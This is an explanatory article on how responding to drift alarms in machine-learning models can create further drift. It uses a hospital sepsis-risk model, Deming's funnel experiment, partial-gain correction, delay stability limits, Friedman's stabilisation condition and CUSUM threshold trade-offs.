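# Feedback loops between drift detection and model changes

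## How a drift alarm becomes part of the system it watches

Drift is a change over time in the data a machine-learning model receives, in the outcomes it predicts, or in the relation between the two. A model learns from past records, so its accuracy depends on the present staying similar to them. Organisations therefore monitor their models, and when a monitored figure moves too far, they retrain the model, adjust its outputs, return to an older version or hand the decision to a person. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on the software development life cycle (SDLC), describes this arrangement as closed-loop control, the principle behind a thermostat. Monitors estimate how far the running system has moved from the conditions under which its builders validated it, and a controller chooses the response.

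A thermostat can rely on its thermometer because heating the room doesn't change the thermometer. But responding to a drift alarm changes the model, often changes what people do, and sometimes changes the measure used to detect drift. The next month's figures then reflect both changes in the world and the effects of the last response, so one alarm can help cause the next.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to score ward patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for the risk that their blood pressure will collapse within six hours. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) discuss a model of this type in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*; the monitoring routine and figures here are hypothetical. When a patient's score passes a set limit, the ward gets a case alert about that patient. Once a month, the hospital's quality team calculates the observed-to-expected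 ratio, which is the number of collapses divided by the sum of the predicted risks of all scored patients. In an ordinary month with 800 patients, the risks might add up to 100, and about 100 patients collapse. If only 78 do, the ratio is 0.78. A ratio far enough from 1 sets off a drift alarm about the monitored system as a whole, and the data team retrains the model on recent records. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked the same ratio monthly for a model of hospital readmissions at Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

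### What can drift

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) attributes drops in a clinical model's performance to changes in the model's inputs $X$ (here blood pressure, heart rate and medication), in the outcome $Y$, or in the relation between them.

The inputs drift when $P(X)$ changes but a patient with given readings runs the same risk as before, as when the hospital opens a cancer ward and begins to score frailer patients. The outcomes drift when $P(Y)$ changes, for example when collapses become more common overall during a bad influenza winter. The relation between inputs and outcomes drifts when $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, so that the same readings now indicate a different risk. Feng and colleagues give the example of a hospital that adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, after which a patient's medication history is associated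 with different later pressures than it was in the training data. Much of the literature uses the names concept drift and real drift only for this change in the relation, and calls a change in the inputs alone virtual drift.

The categories overlap. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, note that Bayes' theorem ties them together, so a change in $P(Y)$ can itself alter $P(Y \mid X)$. They also note that nobody can observe $P(Y \mid X)$ directly. This matters more for feedback, because concept drift detectors usually rely on a model's errors as their measuring instrument, and replacing the model changes that instrument.

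Faults in the data pipeline can look like drift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because a failed join between two database tables has filled the activity counts with zeros, which has no effect on whether subscribers intend to leave. The recorded inputs look alike in both cases, but the first may require retraining the model, while the second requires repairing the join.

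Any of these changes can also be classified by its cause. Intrinsic drift would have happened whatever the model did, as in the influenza winter. Performative drift comes from the model's predictions or from the actions people take on them. The monthly ratio reflects their combined effect.

### From monitoring data to an alarm

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) divides a typical drift detector into four stages: selecting data, optionally condensing them, computing how dissimilar they are, and deciding whether the difference is large enough to count as drift.

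For the hospital, selecting data means choosing a reference window, the past data against which the detector compares new data. This might be the first year after launch. Condensing turns 800 patient records into one ratio. The test statistic is the distance between this month's ratio and the reference average, measured in standard deviations of the reference months. If those months average 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a ratio of 0.78 is 2.2 standard deviations below the average. The final stage compares 2.2 with a threshold, so the alarm goes off if the threshold is 2 but not if it is 3.

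Some of that spread is unavoidable. Quality engineers distinguish common-cause variation, the predictable scatter of a stable process, from special-cause variation, an unexpected change in the process. Feng and colleagues recommend the control chart, a plot of the statistic with its limits drawn in, as a tool for telling them apart. The chart can give a false alarm, which is a drift alarm when nothing relevant has changed. It can also be late to detect a real change, and the time between the change and the alarm is called the detection delay. In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, with one new patient at each time point, the relation between inputs and outcome changed at point 30 and the statistic crossed the chart's limit at point 35, a detection delay of five time points.

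Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but increases false alarms, because noise and real change move the same statistic. The hospital can calculate this trade-off if its monthly ratios are independent and normally distributed. With a stable model, a threshold of 3 produces a false alarm about once in 370 months, and a threshold of 2 about once in 22. If the true ratio drops to 0.80 and stays there, a threshold of 3 has a 16% chance of triggering an alarm each month, and the alarm takes a little over six months on average. With a threshold of 2, the monthly chance is 50% and the average wait is two months.

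Better statistics soften this trade without abolishing it. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure adds up evidence across observations, where the hospital's simple rule judges each month alone. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give its rule as

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(X_n)),$$

where $X_n$ is the newest observation and $\ell(X_n)$ is the logarithm of a ratio: how likely that observation is under the changed distribution, divided by how likely it is under the old one. $W$ hovers near zero before a change and climbs after it. In their worked example, the mean of some noisy observations rises from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th, against a standard deviation of 1, which is far too small a shift to spot by eye. A threshold of 2 catches it 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would respond faster to the shift, but $W$ crosses that line at observation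 112, almost 400 observations before anything has happened. Xie and colleagues measure the tendency to false alarms by the average run length, the expected wait for an alarm if no change ever comes. The false-alarm rate is its reciprocal.

The choice of window also matters, because short windows react faster but give more variable results than long ones. Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that an alarm shows only that two chosen stretches of data differ. When drift is gradual, moving the line between old and new data changes how much drift appears. Outside the laboratory, there is seldom a record of the true change points, so a hospital that retrains after an alarm may never find out whether the alarm was false.

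Outcomes can also arrive late. A collapse in blood pressure shows up within hours, but a loan default may take months. Until outcomes arrive, a team has to monitor the inputs instead, and Leest and colleagues caution that input drift correlates only weakly with loss of performance.

### What a team can do about an alarm

A team can't decide what to do next from a drift alarm alone. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) imagine a shopping site whose logs show a sudden fall in page visits by younger users. The same statistical alarm could have different causes. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily shifted the traffic, in which case the team should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, which calls for retraining. Or a silent change in the data format may have corrupted the feed, which calls for a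 repair.

Retraining refits the model on recent records and can change every prediction. Recalibration is a milder change that keeps the model but maps its scores to new values, so a predicted risk of 40% might become 30%. Patients normally keep the same ranking, but fewer of them now pass the threshold for a case alert. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a paper on diabetic kidney disease, recommends starting with small corrections like recalibration and escalating to partial or full retraining.

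Teams that build on a large language model often use one run by an outside provider, so they edit the prompt (the written instructions sent with each request) rather than the model. In *PRISM*, Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) describe a routine for this at their company, Yellow.ai, which sells customer-service chatbots. Every day, software replays a set of test conversations against the live prompt, and a language model judges the transcripts. A test that used to pass and now fails counts as a drift event. A language model then rewrites the part of the prompt that seems responsible, and an operator reviews the patch. The edit can also change behaviour unrelated to the original failure. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that fixes that look harmless individually can add up to a substantial change in behaviour.

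Rollback restores an earlier version of the model or the prompt. It undoes the team's last change but does not reverse any change in the world. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) consider rollback most necessary when the apparent drift was really corrupted data, because retraining has then fitted the new model to faulty records.

Human intervention can mean that engineers investigate while the old model keeps running, clinicians decide without the score, or the hospital suspends the model. Sadeghian and colleagues prescribe escalating to a person when a detector has flagged drift but too few outcomes have come in to retrain safely. For language-model systems, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) adds switching to a fallback and revising the workflow around the model. If clinicians start to ignore the score, the monthly ratio can change even though the model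 hasn't.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

Discussions of feedback in monitored models often run together two loops that work through different events and on different timescales.

The inner loop starts with a case alert. A nurse sees that a patient is at high risk, the team gives fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure holds. The hospital's records now contain a high score and no collapse. As Balcarcel and colleagues explain, the model then appears to overestimate risk, although the prediction may have been correct and useful. Nobody can observe what would have happened to that patient without the warning. Feng and colleagues conclude that the more effective the model is, the faster its performance will appear to degrade. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, explain that clinicians' actions change the labels, which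 are the recorded outcomes against which a hospital evaluates its model. This loop happens within hours, and it would happen even if the hospital never monitored the model.

The outer loop starts with a drift alarm. The data team changes the model, and the changed model makes different predictions, which supply the monitoring data for the next few months. This loop can occur even if the predictions don't affect outcomes. A forecast cannot change the weather, but retraining a weather model changes its forecast errors, and a detector that works from those errors will register the difference. Sadeghian and colleagues built a waiting period into their system because, without one, a detector that receives the errors of a newly installed model flags the transition itself.

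Any deliberate change to a monitored system can appear as drift. In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026), a software update to a parking service set off a drift alarm about ten minutes after its release. The system required three detectors to agree before it raised the alarm, accepting some delay for the sake of precision. The alarm was correct, because the service was behaving differently, but the operators had caused the change themselves. Davis and colleagues report that a model of suicide risk at Vanderbilt needed a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case during its first year. The number jumped in February 2021, to a median of 136 from then on, because the hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader population. Among the original patients it stayed near 22.

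The two loops join in the sepsis example. Successful treatment lowers the monthly ratio, the low ratio sets off a drift alarm, and the team retrains the model on records in which patients with dangerous readings often did well. The new model may give the same readings a lower risk. If it does, it sends fewer case alerts, some patients go without early treatment, more patients collapse, and the ratio changes again. Davis and colleagues describe this danger as updating away useful signals.

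Responding to a drift alarm can create new variation in three ways. First, the response can correct for noise. If the ratio of 0.78 was due to chance, adjusting a sound model to cancel it pushes the model off target and causes part of next month's deviation, an effect shown in W. Edwards Deming's funnel experiment. Second, the response can change outcomes. New scores send treatment to different patients, whose outcomes become the next data. Machine-learning theorists call this performative prediction. Third, the response can change the reference window, the labels or the judge that grades the outputs, in which case the monitored figure may change even though the quality of the predictions doesn't.

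## How correcting for noise adds variation

The statistician W. Edwards Deming used a funnel and a marble to show how people make a stable process worse by adjusting it. Georgantzas and Orsini, in *Tampering Dynamics*, note that he credited the idea to Lloyd S. Nelson, a statistician at the Nashua Corporation. A stand holds the funnel above a target marked on gridded paper. The experimenter drops a marble through the funnel, and the marble rolls a little before it stops, so it usually misses the target even when the funnel points straight at it. The experimenter marks where the marble stopped and can then move the funnel before the next drop.

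The scatter around the target is common-cause variation. Walter Shewhart, who sketched the first modern control chart at Bell Laboratories in 1924, divided variation into chance and assignable causes. Deming later renamed these common and special causes. Common causes are part of the process, so only a change to the process reduces the variation they produce. For example, lowering the funnel might reduce the scatter because the marble would roll less.

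*Impact of Process Tampering on Variation* (Shraim, 2018) describes two mistakes that Shewhart identified: reacting to common-cause variation as if it had a special cause, and dismissing the effect of a special cause as common-cause variation. Deming called adjusting a process in response to common-cause variation "tampering". A data team does this when it retrains a sound model after a false alarm.

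### The four rules of the funnel

Deming compared four rules for aiming the funnel. Tracking the marble's position left or right of the target is enough to compare them. Measured from the target, the funnel is at $x_n$ on drop $n$ and the marble stops at $y_n = x_n + e_n$, where $e_n$ is the random roll. The rolls are independent, with mean zero and variance $s^2$.

Rule 1 keeps the funnel over the target. The marble's position is then just the roll, with variance $s^2$.

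Rule 2 moves the funnel from its current position to compensate for the last miss. If the marble stops 3 cm to the right of the target, the funnel moves 3 cm to the left. In symbols,

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - y_n = -e_n, \qquad y_{n+1} = e_{n+1} - e_n.$$

Each result now contains two independent rolls, the new one and the last one with its sign reversed, so the variance is $2s^2$. The last roll won't recur, so moving the funnel to cancel it only adds an error to the next drop.

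Rule 3 also compensates for the last miss, but it sets the funnel's new position relative to the target, ignoring any earlier correction. This gives $x_{n+1} = -y_n$ and $y_{n+1} = e_{n+1} - y_n$. Each result reverses the previous one and adds a new roll, so the variance at drop $n$ is $ns^2$. The marble swings from side to side in a pattern that Minitab's *Demonstration of the Deming funnel experiment* compares to a bow tie. The typical miss grows only with the square root of the number of drops, although Georgantzas and Orsini call the swing accelerating.

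Rule 4 puts the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped, so the position follows a random walk, $y_{n+1} = y_n + e_{n+1}$. Its variance is also $ns^2$, but the marble wanders away from the target instead of swinging across it.

The University of Alberta's *The Funnel Experiment* reproduces a table from Deming's book *The New Economics* that applies all four rules to the same 15 rolls. The average squared miss is 7.6 under rule 1, 20.7 under rule 2, 84.7 under rule 3 and 17.8 under rule 4. The rule 2 average is somewhat more than the theoretical double of rule 1's because these rolls happened to change sign often. Under rule 3, the marble landed 16 units from the target on the seventh drop, although no single roll was longer than 5 units.

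### The same rules in model maintenance

Suppose the hospital's sepsis model is sound and its patients aren't changing. The model predicts 100 collapses a month, and the observed-to-expected ratio scatters around 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Under rule 1, the data team records the ratio and leaves the model unchanged.

Under rule 2, the team recalibrates the current model every month to cancel the latest deviation. After a month with only 78 collapses by chance, the team multiplies every predicted risk by 0.78. The next month has the usual 100 collapses, but the recalibrated model predicts 78, so the ratio of observed to predicted collapses is 1.28.

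A team follows rule 3 if it returns to the original model each month and applies a new correction, replacing the previous one when it should combine the two. When the ratio is 0.78, the team multiplies the original risks by 0.78. The next ratio is 1.28, so the team multiplies the original risks by 1.28. The model then predicts 128 collapses, and the ratio returns to 0.78. Prompt editors can make the same mistake by restoring the base prompt each time and adding an instruction to address the latest complaint. For example, users find the answers too long, so the team asks for brevity. The answers become too short, so the team deletes that instruction and asks for detail.

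Rule 4 corresponds to training each version of a model to reproduce the previous version's scores. Every round adds some fitting error, which can't be corrected without recorded outcomes in the training data.

Contracts can encourage tampering too. The Deming Institute lists adjusting a process whenever a result falls outside its requirements as a common form of tampering. A customer may require 90% accuracy every week from a chatbot whose weekly accuracy naturally varies between 88% and 94%. Editing the prompt after each week below 90% would be tampering, even though the supplier has missed the requirement. The supplier needs a better system, which reacting to single weeks won't provide.

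Shraim demonstrated the effect in class with a catapult. Three student volunteers first launched a ball repeatedly without changing the settings, then adjusted the catapult as they went to try to hit a target at 80 inches. The average moved closer to the target, from 82.1 to 78.9 inches, but individual launches became much less predictable, as the distance between the upper and lower control limits grew from 11.1 to 28.1 inches. The limits widened by a factor of about 2.5, compared with the 1.7 or so expected from Rule 2 under Shraim's method of calculating them. The students may have overcorrected, or changing the rubber band and the elevation may have introduced other errors. One team's results from one lesson can't establish the size of the effect. When the students instead made simple improvements, such as holding the catapult steady, the distance between the limits fell to 8.9 inches,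 although practice may have contributed.

### Correcting only part of a deviation

A team doesn't have to choose between cancelling a deviation completely and ignoring it. The gain, $G$, is the fraction of an observed deviation that a response tries to cancel. Rule 2 has a gain of 1. With a gain of 0.5, the hospital would respond to a ratio of 0.78 by multiplying its predicted risks by 0.89. The setting now follows

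$$x_{n+1} = x_n - G\,y_n = (1-G)\,x_n - G\,e_n.$$

For the hospital, $x$ is the model's true calibration error and $y$ is the deviation that the monthly report shows. (The ratio isn't exactly additive, but for small deviations the approximation is close.) Once the process has settled, the variance of $x$ is the same from one month to the next. Calling it $V$ gives $V = (1-G)^2V + G^2s^2$, and therefore $V = Gs^2/(2-G)$. Adding the noise in the new reading gives the output variance:

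$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \frac{2s^2}{2-G}.$$

A gain of 1 gives a variance of $2s^2$, as rule 2 did. A gain of 0.5 gives $1.33s^2$, and a gain of 0.2 gives $1.11s^2$. Gains above 1 overcorrect, and at 1.5 the variance is $4s^2$. At a gain of 2, the process never settles, because each correction moves an existing error just as far to the other side of the target.

On a stable process, any correction is worse than none, though a small one does little damage. If the team fully cancels every deviation, readings also cross the three-standard-deviation limits more often, about once in 30 months instead of once in 370.

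Some of the variance in $y$ comes from noise in the reading and doesn't reflect the quality of the model. Control Global's *Methods to assess whether a change warrants correction via controls* gives the example of a flow meter on a pipe. Turbulence can make the reading vary by perhaps 2% of full scale even when the flow is constant. Adjusting the valve in response would make the actual flow vary. In the hospital, the number of collapses varies by chance. If the model had no calibration error, fully correcting for that variation would introduce one with a standard deviation of 0.10.

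### When the process really does drift

All of this assumes that the right setting does not change. In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, MacGregor (1990) accepted that active control can increase variance in some situations, but objected that these are uncommon in the continuous process industries, which had used active control with excellent results for decades. Georgantzas and Orsini note that he used the funnel experiment to compare control with no control when the process mean drifts.

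Drift is easy to add to the model. Let the true level take an independent random step each period, with variance $qs^2$, so that $q$ measures how large the drift is compared with the noise. *Variable sampling interval control strategies for a process control problem*, a thesis at Virginia Tech, describes a process in this way: the mean follows a random walk, and each observation is the mean plus a random error. The variance of $x$ now satisfies $V = (1-G)^2V + G^2s^2 + qs^2$, and the output variance becomes

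$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = s^2\left[1 + \frac{G^2 + q}{G(2-G)}\right].$$

The $G^2$ in the numerator is noise that the corrections copy into the process, and $q$ is new drift. The denominator reflects how quickly the corrections remove old errors. A low gain lets drift build up, while a high gain copies too much noise. Differentiating gives the least variance where

$$G^2 + qG - q = 0.$$

If $q = 0.1$, the hospital's true ratio typically moves by about 0.03 a month, against monthly noise of 0.10. The best gain is about 0.27, which gives an output variance of $1.37s^2$, compared with $2.1s^2$ under full correction. With no correction, the variance grows by $0.1s^2$ every month without limit, but it takes 11 months to reach $2.1s^2$. A hospital that starts with a well-calibrated model would therefore do better to leave it alone for most of a year than to cancel each month's deviation in full.

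The balance changes with the amount of drift. Variances here are in multiples of $s^2$:

| Drift, $q$ | Best gain | Variance at best gain | Variance with full correction | Variance after 12 periods without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 2.01 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 1.37 | 2.10 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 2.62 | 3.00 | 13.00 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 11.92 | 12.00 | 121.00 |

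The first row is Deming's funnel. In the last row, almost everything the team observes is real movement, so full correction is nearly ideal and leaving the process alone would be disastrous. *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control* (Kramer and Box, 1992) uses simple examples to show that the best control scheme depends on the disturbance, how the process responds to adjustment, and the costs. Deming and MacGregor can both be right because they were describing different sorts of process.

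Partial correction works because the setting responds to a weighted average of past disturbances. With a gain of 0.27, the latest month counts for 27%, the month before for 20% and the one before that for 14%. Chance deviations in different months partly cancel, while a lasting shift shows up in all of them. The Virginia Tech thesis estimates the process mean with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements. For this random walk, the filter's gain converges to the value given by the equation above.

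A team will rarely know $q$ precisely and doesn't need to. At $q = 0.1$, any gain between 0.2 and 0.4 keeps the variance within 3% of the minimum. Box and Luceño (1997) devote a section of *Statistical control by monitoring and feedback adjustment* to this insensitivity and another to a compromise value for the gain.

Telling a stable process from a slowly drifting one is harder. At $q = 0.1$, the difference between readings one month apart has a variance of $2.1s^2$, compared with $2s^2$ for a stable process, and no hospital could detect that gap from a few years of monthly data. Readings a year apart are more informative because the variance of their difference is $3.2s^2$, compared with $2s^2$ for a stable process. But this comparison works only if the team leaves the model unchanged for the year, so a team that corrects every month never collects the data it needs.

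### How one false alarm leads to another

Most teams wait for a drift alarm before they change anything. This prevents most tampering, but teams still respond to the largest deviations, and fully correcting a large chance deviation does more damage than fully correcting a small one.

If the limits are three standard deviations ($3s$) from the target and a sound model's reading crosses one by chance, full correction moves the model at least $3s$ in the opposite direction. The model now has a real offset, and its readings are centred on or beyond the opposite limit. This raises the monthly probability of an alarm from 0.27% to at least about one half. The offset remains until the next alarm, so the average wait for that alarm is at most two months.

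The hospital's ratio makes this worse. If 100 collapses are expected in a month and only 70 occur by chance, the ratio of 0.70 reaches the lower limit and the team multiplies its predicted risks by 0.70. The model then predicts 70 collapses for the following month, so more than 91 would push the ratio over the upper limit of 1.30. Because the true expected number is still 100, with a standard deviation of 10, the probability of this happening is about 80%.

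The second alarm is correct because the model has become miscalibrated. An investigation will find the error, and correcting it will help. If the team again cancels the whole deviation, the remaining offset is usually smaller than $s$, and the chance of a third alarm the next month falls to about 3%, so the chain of alarms tends to be short. But the hospital's records would show two alarms in opposite directions and two corrections, the second of which clearly improved the model. A reader of those records could easily conclude that the patient population was unstable and that the hospital needed closer monitoring.

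Partial correction makes it less likely that responding to a false alarm will trigger another alarm. With a gain of 0.5, correcting for a false alarm at exactly three standard deviations leaves an offset of $1.5s$ and a 7% chance of an alarm in the next month. With a gain of 0.27, the chance is a little over 1%. But if the team acts only on alarms, a moderate offset can persist for a long time. Partial correction also responds too weakly to a real and lasting jump, for which full correction would be about right. The team can't tell from one reading whether an alarm is false or reflects a real jump. A lower alarm threshold starts more chains in which correcting for a false alarm triggers another alarm.

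### Leaving small deviations alone

A dead band is a range around the target within which nobody makes an adjustment. Waiting for a drift alarm and then cancelling the whole deviation is a crude version that applies the band to a single reading. A better version applies the band to an estimate of the current level.

Del Castillo and Göb (2019) derive a dead band from costs, extending a 1963 analysis by George Box and Gwilym Jenkins. In their model, two outputs drift and two settings can compensate. Each adjustment costs the same whatever its size, and the cost of being off target rises with the square of the distance. The cheapest policy is to adjust only when the predicted outputs are far enough from their targets. Model changes fit this description well, since a hospital has to validate and approve a new version whether the change is large or small.

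In the hospital example with $q = 0.1$, each new reading has a weight of 0.27, and the dead band extends one standard deviation either side of the target. A single monthly reading at $3s$ moves the estimate from zero to $0.81s$, which is still inside the band, so the team does nothing. If the next reading is also at $3s$, the estimate rises to $1.40s$, which is outside the band, and the team adjusts by $1.40s$ rather than $3s$.

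With a band of this width, the team would adjust about once every 14 months on average, and the output variance would be roughly $1.6s^2$, modestly higher than the $1.37s^2$ for the best monthly correction. Box and Luceño devote a chapter to feedback control when adjustments cost money, including schemes of this kind, which they call bounded adjustment.

### When the information arrives late

So far, this month's reading has been available in time to correct next month's setting. For outcomes such as loan defaults, it would not be. If each correction uses a reading that is $d$ periods old, the rule becomes

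$$x_{n+1} = x_n - G\,y_{n-d}.$$

The team keeps correcting an error after removing it, because the readings are out of date. Suppose a calibration error of +0.10 appears in a model with no noise, and each month the team corrects the full error shown in readings that are one month old. The monthly errors are then +0.10, +0.10, 0, −0.10, −0.10 and 0, and the sequence repeats. If the readings are two months old, the successive peaks are +0.10, −0.20 and +0.40, and the swings keep growing.

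There is an exact limit on the gain. Ignoring noise, try a solution in which the error is proportional to $z^n$. Substituting it into the rule gives $z^{d+1} - z^d + G = 0$. The errors die out if every solution for $z$ has a size below 1, and as $G$ rises from zero, the first solutions to reach size 1 do so at an angle of $\pi/(2d+1)$. The loop is therefore stable only for

$$0 < G < 2\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)}\right).$$

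The upper limit on the gain is 2 when the readings are current, 1 when they are one period old, and 0.62 when they are two periods old. A lender that corrects its model every month, using defaults recorded six months earlier, would have to keep its gain below 0.24. At the limit, the error repeats every $2(2d+1)$ periods, where $d$ is the delay in periods. With monthly corrections and a two-month delay, the cycle lasts ten months, which a manager could easily mistake for a seasonal pattern.

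Delay also adds variance at gains well below the limit. On a stable process with a gain of 0.5, the output variance is $1.33s^2$ with current readings and $1.6s^2$ with readings one period old. With a gain of 0.9, the same delay raises the variance from $1.8s^2$ to $6.9s^2$.

One remedy is to make smaller adjustments. Kramer (1990), in *Process Control From An Economic Point of View*, notes that when control actions take effect late, the scheme with the lowest output variance can require excessive adjustment. He compared damped schemes, which penalize large adjustments, with schemes that monitor at longer intervals. Luceno and Box (1994), in *Discrete Proportional-Integral Control with Constrained Adjustment*, found that constraining the adjustments greatly reduces them with only a small increase in output error.

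Correcting less often can also help. If readings arrive two months late and the team changes the model once a quarter, it can base each correction on a reading taken after the previous correction. The limit on the gain is then 2 again, but the team will respond more slowly to real drift.

### Friedman's condition

The economist Milton Friedman studied the same problem in government policy. A government trying to smooth out booms and slumps acts on late and noisy information, and its spending may arrive after the slump has ended. In *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability* (1966, a reprint of an essay from the early 1950s), Friedman examines when such a policy makes the economy more stable. Forder and Monnery, in *Why did Milton Friedman win the Nobel Prize?*, consider this formal analysis his most important contribution on stabilisation policy and say economists have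 paid it relatively little attention since 1976.

The condition follows from the variance of a sum. Let the disturbance have standard deviation $\sigma_D$. This is the variation that would have occurred without any correction. Let the effect of the correction have standard deviation $\sigma_C$, and let $r$ be the correlation between them. The variance of the result is

$$\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_C^2 + 2r\,\sigma_D\,\sigma_C.$$

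This is smaller than $\sigma_D^2$ only if

$$r < -\frac{\sigma_C}{2\sigma_D}.$$

A correction that opposes the disturbance on average can still increase the total variance. If it varies as much as the disturbance, it reduces the variance only when the correlation between the two is below −0.5. For smaller corrections, a weaker negative correlation is enough. The best size is $\sigma_C = -r\sigma_D$, where $r$ is the correlation and $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_D$ are the standard deviations of the correction and the disturbance. This reduces the variance by a fraction $r^2$. With a correlation of −0.5, a correction half the size of the disturbance therefore lowers the variance by 25%, while one of equal size leaves it unchanged.

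Deming's rule 2 fails this test because its correction, the last roll with the sign reversed, is uncorrelated with the disturbance, which is the next roll. Any correction then adds its own variance, and a full-size correction doubles the total variance. Correction can work for MacGregor's processes because they drift, which makes past readings informative about the present.

The condition also limits how late a correction can take effect and still help. Suppose a model's calibration error rises and falls smoothly over a yearly cycle, and the team cancels in full the error it measured some months earlier. The correlation between the correction and the current error is −0.87 with a delay of one month and −0.5 with a delay of two, so the correction helps only if it takes effect in less than two months. At three months the correlation is zero and the variance doubles. At six months the correction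 has the same sign as the current error and doubles the size of every swing.

Applying the test to a live system requires estimating the disturbance without the correction. Factory engineers can often do this by subtracting the known effect of each adjustment from the output. The hospital can do something similar for a simple recalibration by scoring past patients with the old model, as long as the new scores didn't change which patients received treatment.

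## When a more sensitive detector raises total error

Retraining replaces a whole model, whereas moving the funnel changes one setting. The new model can be worse than the old one even if it is on target on average. If a team lowers its alarm threshold too far, retraining after false alarms causes more mistakes than earlier detection prevents.

### What an unneeded retraining costs

Suppose a false alarm leads a data team to replace a sound model with one trained on recent records. The new model usually has less data to learn from. For many simple models, the extra error due to limited data is roughly proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training cases, so a model trained on a tenth of the records has about ten times as much of this error.

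An experiment by Gower-Winter and colleagues helps to isolate the accuracy lost by discarding old data. They retrained two random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote on each case, on the same schedule. One forest learned only from the latest batch of data and the other from every case so far. The forest with the full history was more accurate on 8 of 11 data sets. On a set of weather records, for example, it was right about rain 79.1% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the other. Discarding old data helps when they have become misleading, as on a stream of insect recordings with abrupt changes, where using the full history lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 63.2%.

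A retrained model also loses what the old one had learned about conditions that are missing from the recent records. If the hospital retrains its sepsis model on summer patients, the training data will include few people with influenza. The new model may then do badly in winter, which will give the quality team another drift alarm.

Even if a new model is as accurate as the old one, it makes its mistakes on different patients. Nurses have to relearn which scores to doubt, and a threshold chosen for the old scores may trigger too many or too few case alerts.

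Let $C$ be the number of extra errors that one unneeded retraining causes. Suppose a service makes 1,000 predictions a day, and its new model starts out one percentage point less accurate than the old one and catches up steadily over 40 days. The new model makes about 10 extra errors on the first day and almost none on the last, so $C$ is about 200.

### Finding the best threshold

For the CUSUM procedure, which adds up the logarithms of likelihood ratios, simple formulas link the alarm threshold $h$ to the number of errors.

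While nothing has changed, each day's likelihood ratio averages 1. If the days are independent, the product of the ratios over any fixed run of days also averages 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 reaches $\exp(h)$ with probability at most $\exp(-h)$. The false alarm rate is therefore roughly $\exp(-h)$ a day, which falls exponentially as the threshold rises.

After a real change, the sum rises by an average of $K$ a day, where $K$ is the evidence from one day's data. $K$ is larger when the change is larger or there is more data. The detection delay is about $h/K$ days.

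Suppose drift occurs $r$ times a day and causes $u$ extra errors a day until the team detects it. The expected number of extra errors per day is then

$$C\exp(-h) + \frac{r\,u\,h}{K}.$$

Raising $h$ slightly reduces the cost of false alarms at the rate $C\exp(-h)$ and increases the cost of delay at the rate $ru/K$. The total is lowest where these rates are equal, at

$$h = \ln\left(\frac{KC}{ru}\right).$$

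The following numbers are made up for illustration. Let $C$ be 200, as above, and let drift occur once every 200 days, so $r = 1/200$. Undetected drift causes 20 extra errors a day, and each day's data provide 0.5 units of evidence. The best threshold is then about 6.9.

| Threshold, $h$ | Days between false alarms | Detection delay (days) | Errors per day from false alarms | Errors per day from delay | Total |
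|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 27.1 | 0.4 | 27.5 |
| 4.9 | 134 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 6.9 | 1,000 | 14 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 8.9 | 7,300 | 18 | 0.03 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 163,000 | 24 | 0.001 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Setting the threshold two units too low adds about 0.9 errors a day, while setting it two units too high adds only about 0.2. This is because delay grows in proportion to the threshold, while false alarms multiply as it falls. A team that is unsure of its figures should therefore lean towards a higher threshold.

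The formula overstates the damage at low thresholds because $\exp(-h)$ is an upper bound on the false-alarm rate. Suppose the daily data are normally distributed and drift shifts their mean by one standard deviation, which makes $K$ exactly 0.5. A standard, more accurate approximation then gives a false alarm about every 39 days at a threshold of 2, instead of every 7. The best threshold falls to about 5, where total error is 1.2 errors a day. At a threshold of 2, total error is still more than four times as high, at 5.6 errors a day. About five in six alarms are false at a threshold of 2, compared with about one in six at a threshold of 5.

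Improving the evidence is a safer way to shorten the delay than lowering the threshold. In the original illustration, doubling $K$ to 1 cuts the lowest possible total from 1.6 to 0.9 errors a day. The team could raise $K$ by monitoring more cases or by choosing a statistic that responds more strongly to the kind of drift it expects.

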